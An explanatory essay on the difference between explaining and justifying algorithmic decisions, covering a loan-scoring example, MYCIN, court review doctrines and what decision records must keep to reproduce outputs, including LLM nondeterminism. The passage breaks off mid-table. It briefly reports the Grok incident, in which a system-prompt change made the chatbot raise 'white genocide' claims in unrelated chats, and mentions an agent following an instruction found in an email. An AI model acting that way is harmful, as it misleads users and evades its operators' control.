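# Explaining versus justifying algorithmic outputs: what counts as evidence in a later review

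## What is the difference between explaining an output and justifying it?

An explanation of an algorithmic output describes how a system got from a given input to that output. A justification gives reasons showing that the output, or a decision based on it, meets the legal or other standards that apply to it. The difference matters most when a decision is examined after it has been made (ex post review). Banks, employers, universities, hospitals and public agencies use software to score, rank or classify people, and people normally dispute a score only after receiving it.

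The audience for an explanation may be the affected person, who has to choose between accepting the result and contesting it. It may also be a court that has to rule on whether the decision was lawful. Regulators tend to look at many decisions by the same firm, and technical experts examine the software for any of these parties or for the firm. These audiences need different accounts of the same decision. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) gives several versions of one loan refusal. The applicant's version says that a missed card payment and a low income led to the refusal. The developer's version lists how much each item contributed to the score and warns that one kind of error remains common among applicants under 30 with low but stable incomes. A new audience changes the vocabulary and the amount of detail, but it does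 not by itself turn an explanation into a justification.

### A refused loan

A model here is a mathematical rule that turns facts about a case, called input features, into a number. The rule multiplies each feature by a weight, which determines how much that feature counts. Developers seldom set the weights by hand. According to *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022), in supervised learning they collect past cases with known outcomes, choose a family of possible rules, and have a program search that family for the rule with the smallest average error on those cases.

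Take a lender whose model has three features:

z = 1.0 − 0.5 × (monthly income in thousands of euros) + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.1 × (years at address)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts z, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. The lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 0.5, which means anyone with z above 0. This model is a logistic regression. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) classifies it as interpretable, meaning that a suitably trained person can understand it from the formula itself.

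An applicant earns 2,000 euros a month, has two missed payments on file and has lived at the same address for four years.

| Term | Value | Weight | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | +1.0 |
| Monthly income (thousands of euros) | 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Missed payments | 2 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Years at address | 4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | +1.2 |

With z at 1.2 the probability is 0.77, and the lender refuses.

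This is a complete explanation of the refusal. Anyone with a calculator can repeat the calculation and work out what would have changed the result. With one missed payment instead of two, the probability would have been 0.60 and the applicant would still have been refused. With none, it would have been 0.40 and the lender would have approved the loan. An income of 4,400 euros would also have led to approval.

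None of this shows whether the applicant really missed two payments, because the formula uses that number without checking it. If both entries belong to another customer with a similar name, the refusal is a mistake even though the arithmetic in the table is correct. To find that error, a reviewer has to look at bank statements, because more detail about the model won't reveal it.

The table also doesn't settle whether a lender may consider years at address at all. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which Górski discusses, requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, so far as it is "necessary and proportionate" to the loan. A lender might argue that a long tenancy is an economic circumstance because it predicts repayment. A borrower might reply that many things predict repayment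 without being a lender's business, and Górski warns that seemingly neutral data can stand in for race or gender. The question matters here because someone with the same income and the same missed payments, but twenty years at one address, gets a z of −0.4 and the loan.

The model outputs 0.77, and the lender refuses the loan because that is above its threshold of 0.5. Tajouri and colleagues insist on separating a system's recommendation from the decision that follows it. Somebody chose 0.5, presumably by weighing the cost of bad debts against the profit on good loans, and a threshold of 0.8 would have given this applicant the loan. Tajouri and colleagues observe that a borrower who is told only that their income is below the required threshold may well ask who set it and why they set it there. Their example of a justification cites the lender's credit policy, the statistics and regulatory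 guidance behind the limit, and the aim of keeping borrowers out of debts they cannot afford.

Developers make other choices earlier, when they train the model. Kirat and colleagues list the choice of data, model family, error measure, and benchmark for judging the finished model, as well as the decision to minimize average error. They reproduce an experiment on artificial data in which minimizing the average error gave a model that was right for 97% of a majority group and 58% of a minority. Minimizing the error of the worst-off group instead gave 83% and 82%. A full account of either model's arithmetic would not help a reader decide which one a lender ought to use.

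Explanation still helps answer such questions, because reviewers often learn from it what needs justifying. Without the formula, nobody outside the bank would know that years at address counted. Górski similarly points out that an applicant who learns that a model penalized them for being 55 has an argument to take to court.

### Explained or not, justified or not

A decision can have an explanation and a justification, one without the other, or neither.

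Tajouri and colleagues imagine a bank that both explains and justifies its refusal of a loan. The bank explains that it refused because the applicant's debts exceed 45% of income. To justify the decision, it cites its credit policy and the national regulation behind it, and says it holds every applicant to the same limit. The applicant can check the calculation and look up the rule.

French university admissions provide an example of explanation without justification. Under APB, the national platform that France used until 2018, oversubscribed courses such as law, medicine and psychology often had to draw lots between candidates of equal merit. A rejected candidate could understand exactly what had happened, but the lottery had no basis in law, as the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, stressed in December 2017.

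Medical imaging is the usual example of an output that can be justified but not explained. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) accept that where there is an objective truth to check against, performance statistics over many cases are central to justifying a system's use. A hospital can therefore have good grounds for relying on a neural network's reading of a scan even if nobody can trace how the network reached it. Because those grounds come from the network's record over thousands of scans, they are weaker support for any particular reading.

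Tajouri and colleagues also describe a case with neither an explanation nor a justification. A company's software rejects every job applicant who lives outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires locally to support the local economy and strengthen community ties. Suppose its actual purpose is to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. Then the stated reason does not explain how the filter came about, and the true reason would not justify the filter if someone challenged it.

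This last example should make a reviewer careful about reasons given after the fact. A justification may legitimately appeal to a norm that played no role in the system's design, since an output can comply with a rule even if nobody had the rule in mind. Such a reason can support the output, but it is not evidence of how the output came about.

### MYCIN and the tetracycline rule

Researchers encountered the distinction long before machine learning became common. In the 1970s and 1980s they built expert systems, programs that applied hand-written if-then rules collected from specialists. One of the best known, MYCIN, advised physicians on infections and antibiotics.

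MYCIN was good at explaining its reasoning. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a physician could respond to one of its questions by typing WHY. The program then printed the goal it was pursuing and the rule that needed the answer. Typing HOW with the number of a fact brought up the rules that had established it, or a reminder that the physician had supplied it. In the paper's sample session, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. WHY brings up Rule 037, under which an organism probably belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria, if it has a certain stain, shape and tolerance of oxygen and the patient caught it outside hospital. The program could do this because it kept a "history tree" of the consultation, which recorded every goal, the rules it had tried for each, and why any rule had failed.

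William Clancey, who worked on the project, then tried to use the same rules to teach medical students, and found that the explanations taught them very little. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of an article from 1983, Clancey takes as an example the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." MYCIN could report that it had applied this rule, but not that the rule was sound because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The program did not contain that knowledge because it gave correct advice without it. Physicians, too, very often could not justify rules that they followed and believed in. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that as a newcomer in 1975 he knew what all the words in the tetracycline rule meant but still did not see why it was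 correct.

William Swartout set out to fill the gap, using as a test case a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to its poisonous one. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows asked how the program calculated things and why it recommended particular steps, such as a temporary reduction. The program could translate its own code into English, so it could state that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 when the patient's calcium was high. It could not add that high calcium, like digitalis itself, makes parts of the heart more likely to start setting their own rhythm. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

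Swartout's remedy was to have another program, XPLAIN, write the adviser and record how it did so. XPLAIN started from the goal of administering digitalis. It drew on a store of medical facts and a store of treatment principles, such as giving less of a drug to a patient who has a condition that worsens the drug's harmful effects. It broke the goal down into instructions that a computer could run and saved each step in a tree. When a physician asked why the finished adviser needed the patient's potassium level, the system traced back up the tree and explained that low potassium and digitalis both raise the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, so the adviser would reduce the dose if potassium was low.

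This is a real justification, but it is only as good as the stored facts and principles. XPLAIN prompted the developer for any numerical weights the reasoning needed, which suggests that the tree could show why a dose should be reduced but not why it should be reduced by a quarter rather than a fifth. The lender's 0.5 has the same problem. Looking back in 1993, Clancey was even more sceptical. The MYCIN researchers had thought of a rule's justification as objective proof that the rule was correct, but he now preferred to call it a design rationale, useful for improving the next version, because people can find reasons for or against almost any rule as circumstances change.

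When a model learns from data, there is less of a rationale to store. The tetracycline rule rested on a medical argument that somebody could have written down. The 0.8 that the lender's model attaches to a missed payment came from a search through data on past borrowers, so its support is statistical, and nobody argued for it. People did have reasons for their choice of features, training data and threshold. Kolářová and Schmude point out that people can fully account for such choices, including the decision to use machine learning and the criteria it should evaluate, even when they cannot understand the model's inner workings.

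### Two questions and a loose vocabulary

Kolářová and Schmude want people subject to a system to get answers to two questions: "What does the system do?" and "Why is the system justified in doing this?" For a single past decision, the questions become how the system got from this input to this output, and whether the output was right and the decision permitted. The refused borrower needs the formula and the three input values to answer the first question, and the payment records, the directive and the lender's credit policy to answer the second. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what a decision record must preserve, similarly ties evidence to how a decision arose, and the rule and the decider's authority to why it holds.

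Other authors draw the line elsewhere, or not at all. Clancey used "explain" and "justify" as synonyms in the 1983 article. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) sets out a legal usage in which an explanation names the main factors behind a decision, and a justification contains that explanation and also shows that the decision was right and just. On this usage, the hospital's untraceable scan reading could never count as justified. Górski considers an explanation in the technical sense insufficient and wants the EU's right to explanation to include a legal justification as well. Muralidharan and Savulescu use "algorithmic justifiability" to mean an algorithm's ability to give people an understanding of why its decision is correct.

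*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses "justification" only for the defence of using a model at all, across everyone it might affect. It divides this defence into an epistemic part, whether the outputs are reliable, and a moral part, which includes fairness and legitimacy. The borrower's wrongly recorded payments would then fall under contestability, which leaves the borrower to find the error.

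The widest disagreement is over whom a justification has to satisfy. Tajouri and colleagues report that for Clément Hénin and Daniel Le Métayer, two researchers who drew the distinction earlier, a justification must refer to an external norm, such as a law or an ethical principle. Tajouri and colleagues drop that condition and ask for reasons that the affected person can accept as reasonable. The two tests can give different results, as Parcoursup, the platform that replaced APB in 2018, shows. Its designers maintain that it complies with French and European law, and most rejected applicants do not dispute this. They complain that a good student deserves a place on his or her chosen course. If the designers are right about the law, the rejections are justified in Hénin and Le Métayer's sense, but the justification has failed by Tajouri and colleagues' account. A court reviewing a rejection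 has to use a test based on an external norm, because the losing side in a lawsuit often remains unconvinced by a sound judgment.

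## Does the law ask for the process behind a decision or for reasons that support it?

Courts mostly ask for reasons that support a decision. They can usually judge whether the decision meets a legal norm without knowing what the decider was thinking, and when the decider is human they rarely find out. In some kinds of case, however, a decision that good reasons support still fails because of how the decider reached it.

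### The judge's hunch

Hutcheson (1929), a federal trial judge in Texas, wrote in *The Judgment Intuitive* that in difficult cases he went through all the available material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch. In one patent case he told the lawyers that if the device contained a real invention, his mind would "give back an answering flash". The hunch came, he found for the patent, and he then wrote an opinion so well argued that both sides accepted the result. He distinguished the decision from the "apologia" for it, the text in which a judge explains or excuses the decision.

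Legal realists used such admissions against formalists, who presented judgments as deductions from rules. In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), Richard Wasserstrom tried to settle the dispute by arguing that the two camps were describing different things. The process of discovery is how a judge arrives at a conclusion, including the influence of hunches and temperament. In the process of justification, the judge looks for premises that support the conclusion and tests whether they do. Wasserstrom imagined a scientist who writes 1,000 chemical formulas on slips of paper, draws one from a hat and announces a vaccine against cancer. The draw explains how the scientist arrived at the formula, but only trials can show whether the vaccine works.

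Wasserstrom held that a written judgment reports the justification for a decision, and that the justification is what matters. *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions* (Silveira, 2014) traces the same preference through later legal theory. The philosopher Joseph Raz went further and held that a person conforms to a norm by doing what it prescribes, even by accident.

Finding a decision and justifying it are less separate in practice. Wasserstrom himself accepted that the need to justify a decision guides the search for one, since a judge who can find no support for a hunch ought to drop it. Silveira finds the two categories too coarse and divides each into reasons, acts and processes. On this scheme, the reasons in a judgment may be the ones that led the judge to the decision or ones the judge found afterwards, and a reader of the judgment cannot tell which.

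### What people know about their own reasons

A reviewer who wanted the real process behind a human decision would normally have to ask the person who made it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence that the answer is often wrong. In one of their own studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

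Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by consulting a general theory about what would plausibly cause them, rather than by looking back at the process. Another experiment supports this. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with and some without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage. Students who had read it still believed it had made the passage more moving, by nearly the same amount as students who had not read it predicted.

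The two psychologists acknowledged that they had chosen to study situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish.

Newer evidence is more favourable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights calculated from their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen every choice they made, which suggests that they were not just guessing from their behaviour.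 They were less reliable in reporting how they had decided, such as whether they had looked at only one attribute.

These participants had no reason to hide anything, but an official defending a contested refusal does. Good introspection alone would therefore not make officials' accounts of their decisions trustworthy.

### The duty to give reasons

Public authorities in Europe must give reasons for their decisions. Jacob Slosser, a legal scholar writing on Verfassungsblog in 2022, describes this duty (*begrundelse* in Danish, *Begründung* in German, *motivation* in French) as an obligation to provide the legal basis for the decision. An official who refuses a permit has to state the rule and the facts that bring the case under it, but not the circumstances in which they decided, such as how many files they had already handled that day.

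*Explainable AI and Law* (Richmond, Muddamsetty and colleagues, 2023) reports a comparison of the duty to explain decisions in Germany, France, Denmark, the UK, EU law and European human rights law. The rules differ slightly, but none of the six requires an exhaustive causal account of how a decision came about. What lawyers call an explanation is therefore usually a justification, and Richmond and colleagues warn against confusing it with a technical account of a system. The EU's right to an explanation of certain automated decisions is separate from this duty.

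*Reviewing Algorithmic Decision Making in Administrative Law* (Lang, 2021) starts with *Baker v. Canada* (1999), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that fairness sometimes requires written reasons, for instance when a decision is very important to the person or the law provides for an appeal. The Court later held in *Newfoundland Nurses* that weak reasons do not breach this duty as long as some reasons are given. In *Vavilov* (2019), however, it ruled that where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker's own reasons must justify the outcome, even if the outcome could be justified on other grounds.

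Katherine Strandburg, an American law professor, argues that the law asks for reasons because nobody can observe a decider's thinking, and the decider may be unable or unwilling to report it. Others can, however, check an argument that the decision fits the accepted rules. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), Strandburg adds that explanations also matter to the people who design a decision system. In a large benefits agency, for example, the officials who write the criteria cannot correct a bad rule unless they know how caseworkers apply the criteria.

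If the law doesn't require people to reveal the thought processes behind their decisions, requiring software to be transparent can look unfair. John Zerilli and co-authors argued in 2019 that people hold algorithms to a double standard, partly because they overestimate how transparent human deciders are. They wanted algorithmic decisions explained the way people justify their own actions, in terms of aims and considerations, rather than in terms of a system's internal architecture. Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2020) similarly criticize researchers for being unwilling to apply "the human standard" that administrative law already contains. They propose an "administrative Turing test" for continually checking AI-supported decisions.

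The human standard is stricter than this argument suggests, because judges do sometimes look behind an official's reasons.

### Reasons that come too late

In the United States, a reviewing court has less freedom to uphold an agency's decision for a reason the agency did not give than it has with a trial judge's decision. The rule comes from the US Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission, which regulates securities markets, was considering plans to reorganize the company. The Commission found no fraud and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price, but it barred them from converting those shares into stock of the new company. Its reason was that courts do not let people in a position of trust trade this way.

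The Supreme Court found that courts had established no such rule. The Commission's lawyers then offered a better argument, based on the agency's long experience of how managers control the timing of a reorganization. The Court refused to uphold the order on that basis because the Commission had not relied on it when it acted. The Court did not hold that the argument was wrong.

The test is whether the grounds in the agency's own record support the order. An appeal court, by contrast, affirms a lower court's correct result even if the judge gave a wrong reason, because sending the case back would waste time. The US Supreme Court explained this difference by the division of powers. Congress had entrusted certain policy judgments to the agency, and a court that supplied a missing one would be making policy itself. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the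 Court also regularly upholds federal statutes on grounds that Congress never stated.

*Chenery* requires the agency itself to give its reasons when it makes a decision, but not to reveal what anyone was thinking. After the case went back, the Commission reached the same result on the basis of its experience, and the Supreme Court upheld that order in 1947. If a federal agency refuses a benefit because a program returned a low score, its lawyers cannot save that decision with a reasonable argument they work out later. The rule does not apply to private lenders.

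### A reason that nobody held

In 2018 the US Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. His stated reason was that the Department of Justice had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the US Supreme Court (2019) held that the decision was reasonable on the evidence and reasonably explained, but sent it back because the explanation did not match what had happened.

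The standard for such a finding is high. A court normally considers only the explanation the agency gave at the time and the official record. It may not reject a stated reason merely because officials had other, unstated ones, and political motives alone do not invalidate a policy. Only a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" justifies an inquiry into officials' thinking.

The challengers in this case had more than 12,000 pages of internal documents, which showed that Ross began working towards the question about a week after taking office. They gave no hint that he was then considering the Voting Rights Act. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first approached two offices that did not enforce the Act. The Justice Department sent its request only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General,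 and its letter drew heavily on contributions from Ross's department. The majority concluded that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived". It did not rule that a citizenship question was unlawful in itself, but the government soon dropped the plan.

The Court therefore accepted the reason as a justification but rejected it as an explanation. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented from this part of the ruling, thought the first finding should have ended the case. He objected that the Court had never struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason, and he predicted endless disputes over motive. Murray (2020), in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law*, also considers the decision wrong and argues that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, does not forbid pretextual explanations.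 Even on the majority's view, reviews of this depth should be rare, and most people who challenge an official decision will never see a comparable set of documents.

### Discrimination, bias and improper purpose

Claims of intentional discrimination depend on how the decision was actually made. In American employment cases without direct proof, courts often follow three steps from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The worker first presents facts that suggest discrimination, such as being qualified for a job that the employer denied them and then kept open. The employer must then offer a lawful reason. The worker can still try to prove that this reason is a pretext, so a plausible justification does not end the case.

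Some claims can begin with outcomes alone. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) note in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that in employment, housing and jury selection, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to make the decision-maker explain it. The claimant does not need a confession or an incriminating email at that stage.

Software has no motive, so an inquiry into intent has to examine the people who chose it. The code of the hiring filter that admits only applicants from one affluent neighbourhood shows the rule, but a reviewer would need evidence about the managers to learn why they adopted it. Slosser and Olsen (2025) argue in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* that a machine's lack of motive does not make a legal explanation impossible.

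Courts use a different test for bias because they can seldom get proof that prejudice changed the result. Canadian procedural fairness includes a right to an impartial hearing, and judges ask whether a well-informed person would perceive bias. In *Baker*, an immigration officer wrote notes on a Jamaican woman's request to stay in Canada. The officer dwelt on her mental illness and number of children, and predicted that she would be a great strain on the welfare system. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the notes satisfied the duty to give reasons for the refusal, but also that they gave the appearance of bias.

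An authority can also use a power it really has for the wrong purpose, which EU law calls misuse of powers. Under the test in *Fedesa* (1990), the Court of Justice asks whether objective, relevant and consistent evidence indicates that the authority acted exclusively or mainly for a purpose other than the stated one. A city that sends food inspectors only to restaurants owned by the mayor's critics could fail a test of this kind even if every kitchen was dirty.

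None of these tests requires a complete history of the decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that when the law requires a person to explain a decision, it is usually to learn whether and how particular factors affected the outcome. A court may want to know what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the result, or why two similar people got different decisions. These causal questions are narrow, so the law can examine a decision-maker's process in a discrimination case without making a full causal account part of the general duty to give reasons.

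### Neurons and weights

Advocates of equal treatment sometimes argue that machines need not explain their weights because humans need not explain their neurons. This is right about the duty to give reasons. No court expects a benefits officer to provide a brain scan, and a printout of a billion weights would be no more useful to a claimant. Under the European standard that Richmond and colleagues describe, an official who adopts a model's recommendation has to do little more than check it and state the legal grounds the official acted on, provided those grounds hold up.

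Some legal claims don't depend on the decision-maker's reasoning at all. Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that under American product liability law, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without showing how the manufacturer chose the design.

The comparison with human decision-makers does not justify withholding everything about a model's process. Between the activity of neurons and the reasons written up afterwards, there is a middle level of explanation that covers which facts counted in the decision and whether any of them was forbidden. Courts ask human decision-makers about these facts in discrimination and pretext cases. A company that refuses to answer the same questions about its model is claiming an exemption that its own managers do not have.

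The case for asking how a decision was made is stronger when one model makes many decisions. A prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants that officer handles, and a colleague may decide differently. A lender's model applies the same weights to everybody, so one bad weight can affect thousands of people before anybody complains. Strandburg observes that people who cannot understand a tool also find it harder to judge whether its criteria will suit unusual cases. However, patterns in the outcomes are easier to detect when thousands of decisions follow one rule.

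An engineer can often test whether an input affected a model's decision by changing only that input and running the same model on the same application again, provided that the owner kept both. Humans have an excuse for not providing such a test, because a judge cannot decide the same case afresh with a defendant of another race. The lending example used this test to compare four and twenty years at one address. Such a test can miss a stand-in for race, such as a postcode.

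A human decider, however, is easier to cross-examine than a model. Lawyers can put an official under oath, ask follow-up questions, and compare the answers with emails and with what colleagues remember. A model cannot testify. Its developers can describe how they built and tested it, but they may not know why it refused a particular applicant.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that requiring reasons serves the law largely by restraining human judgment, because an official who expects to write reasons decides more slowly and avoids results that would be hard to defend. Having another program describe a model's output afterwards does not restrain the model in this way. They conclude that explanations given to the affected person can still make a decision look legitimate but lose most of their power to improve it. This weakens the case for simply extending the human duty to give reasons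 to models, but it does not justify asking less of the people who build and use them.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended in 2017 that AI systems be held, for now, to a standard of explanation similar to the one for humans. They also noted that some explanations are easy for a person to give but hard for a machine, and vice versa. The legal standard for humans already varies with the kind of review.

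| Type of review | What the reviewer asks | Does the actual process matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to give reasons (Europe) | Do the stated rule and facts support the decision? | No full causal account required |
| Appeal from a lower US court | Is the result correct? | Usually not; a wrong reason can be harmless |
| US agency action under *Chenery* | Do the grounds the agency relied on at the time support its action? | The recorded grounds matter; private thoughts do not |
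| Pretext (US agencies) | Is the stated reason genuine or contrived? | Yes, after a strong showing of bad faith |
| Intentional discrimination | Did a protected trait motivate the decision? | Yes |
| Discriminatory outcomes | Does the process exclude one group disproportionately, and can the decision-maker defend it? | Only after the statistics raise the question |
| Bias (Canada) | Would a well-informed person perceive bias? | Signs of partiality are enough |
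| Misuse of powers (EU) | Was the exclusive or main purpose different from the stated one? | Yes, through objective evidence of purpose |
| Strict product liability (US) | Did a defective product cause the injury? | No |

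## What must be kept so that an output can be reproduced later?

To repeat a model's calculation, a reviewer needs the original input, the same version of the model, its settings, the software and hardware it ran on, and any random numbers it used. Even with all of these, a large language model on a busy server may not produce the same text again, because other requests on the server can affect the result. The operator should therefore keep the output as well.

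A decision record is everything an organisation keeps about one output. Reconstructability means that a later reviewer can reproduce the output from that record, or at least retrace how the system reached it.

### The parts of a decision record

An output can be written as a function:

y = f(x; weights, configuration, seed)

Here x is the input and f is the program that runs the model. The weights come from training. The configuration includes settings such as the lender's threshold of 0.5. The seed is the number a program starts from when generating its random choices, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.

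The x in this formula is the input after preprocessing. The lender's model received the number 2 for missed payments, but a bank's files contain dates and amounts, and another program turned them into a count. That program may have counted only the last two years, or treated a payment three days late as missed. If the lender keeps the 2 and discards the files, a reviewer can repeat the arithmetic but cannot tell a false entry from a faulty count. If it keeps only the files, nobody can be sure the model received a 2.

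Losing the model version is worse, because the current version will still produce plausible answers. Suppose the lender retrains its model after refusing the applicant, and the weight on a missed payment falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The new model also refuses the applicant, with a probability of default of 0.55. If one of the two missed payments then turns out to belong to someone else, the new model gives 0.475 and approves the loan, which suggests that the false entry decided the case. The old model gives 0.60 with one missed payment and would have refused the loan anyway, so a reviewer can tell whether the error mattered only by using the old weights.

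Settings can change an output while the weights stay the same. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.77 but doesn't have the lender's threshold cannot tell whether the lender's rule required a refusal or an employee overrode it. A chatbot's settings include its system prompt, the text that the developer places before every conversation. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). Without dated copies of the prompt, an investigator could easily have blamed the training.

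The record should include the hardware and software used, because different chips and program libraries round numbers differently. This would change the lender's decision only for an applicant almost exactly on the threshold. But without that record, a reviewer who reruns the model and gets a slightly different result cannot tell whether the new setup caused the difference or somebody altered the weights.

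Keeping a record of random choices matters most when chance decides the outcome, as it did when France's APB platform drew lots for university places. To check a rejection, a court would need the random seed or the list of numbers drawn. Without one of these, nobody could tell whether the candidate was unlucky or an official had moved them down the ranking.

Language models also use chance. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token, so it needs no seed.

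### Three grades of reconstruction

The strictest standard of reproducibility is a rerun that matches the original output bit for bit. Such a match shows that the recorded input and model produce the recorded output, whether or not it also counts as an explanation.

A rerun can also match within a tolerance. On a different machine, the lender's output of 0.768525 might change in its fifteenth decimal place, which would not affect the decision when the threshold is 0.5. The reviewer should set the tolerance before the rerun and make it small compared with the output's distance from the threshold, so that it doesn't hide a difference that would have changed the decision.

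The least demanding grade is an account that lets a reviewer trace how the output was produced but not rerun the process, such as MYCIN's history tree. Even a detailed account can leave an important gap, because a reviewer generally needs a working copy of the model to test whether changing one fact would have changed the result. Simple written rules are an exception, because a person can apply them by hand.

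### Why the same input can give different outputs

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common 64-bit format keeps about 16 digits. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 would take 22 digits, so the computer rounds the sum back to 10^20 and the 0.1 disappears. The order of the steps then changes the answer:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

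0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. They also took eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero, summed them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and got 102 different results, all tiny.

To produce each token, a language model performs an enormous number of additions, normally in a fixed order as long as the workload stays the same. When Thinking Machines Lab ran the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the results were identical to the last bit. GPUs split work among many cores that may finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this is not the main cause of a model's varying answers, although many engineers had blamed it.

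A shared server processes requests from different users together in batches, and the batch size changes with the workload. In a large batch, each core can add up the numbers for one request by itself. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the program may split one request's sum among several cores and then combine the partial sums.

When each result is rounded to three significant digits, the order of addition can change the sum. A single core that adds 1230 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1234, rounds it to 1230, adds 4 and rounds to 1230 again. If another core adds the two fours first, the sum is 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240. The same request can therefore give different results if a busier server adds the numbers in a different order.

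To measure the effect on text, the team gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued Feynman's place of birth with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The two continuations presumably had almost equal scores, so a rounding difference was enough to reverse their order. Because each new token depends on the text before it, one different word can change the rest of the answer.

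Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true. In an assessment of a benefits claim, the two closest candidates might be "sufficient" and "insufficient".

The remedy is to make the program add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. With this change all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. The team had put little effort into speed, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

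An average overhead can understate the slowdown on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which a single request for deterministic output forced the whole batch onto the slower method and cut its throughput by 56%. The paper proposes generating text at normal speed, checking it under fixed conditions and going back wherever the check fails, so that most of the overhead falls on the requests that need a repeatable answer. *CoRun* (2026) reports that most of the fast calculations it examined give a token the same result anywhere in a batch if the batch keeps the same shape, and its system uses scheduling and padding to exploit this.

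Making the arithmetic repeatable does not always make the output reproducible, because a server may process a long prompt in pieces, or delete stored intermediate results and recalculate them. *Vosti* (2026) points out that even a perfectly repeatable calculation gives a different answer if the rest of the system passes it different inputs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes numerical differences from the randomness of sampling, and a saved seed controls only the latter.

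An operator who wants exact reruns has to turn on deterministic processing before the decision. Otherwise, a later reviewer would have to recreate the server's load at every step, which means knowing how many other people's requests it was handling.

If the operator kept the text and the model, the reviewer can still do a weaker check, reconstruction within a tolerance. The reviewer feeds the recorded answer back to the model token by token and checks whether each token was the most likely choice or very close to it. "Queens" and "New York City" would both pass. This check would expose an answer that the model was very unlikely to have generated. It cannot show which of two nearly equally likely words the model originally produced, so the reviewer has to get the original output from the record.

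### When the system acts on the world

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as browsing websites, running code or making purchases. Its later inputs depend on its earlier actions and on what people, programs and other agents do while it runs. Even a deterministic model can act differently on a second run if a web page has changed since the first.

Ezell and colleagues ask for three kinds of record because an investigator may have to determine whether a fault lay in the system, in the circumstances of the task, or in how the agent handled what it read.

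| Kind of record | What to keep | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside text the agent read, its written reasoning, actions, outputs and timestamps, for each component | Did an email contain the instruction that the agent followed? |
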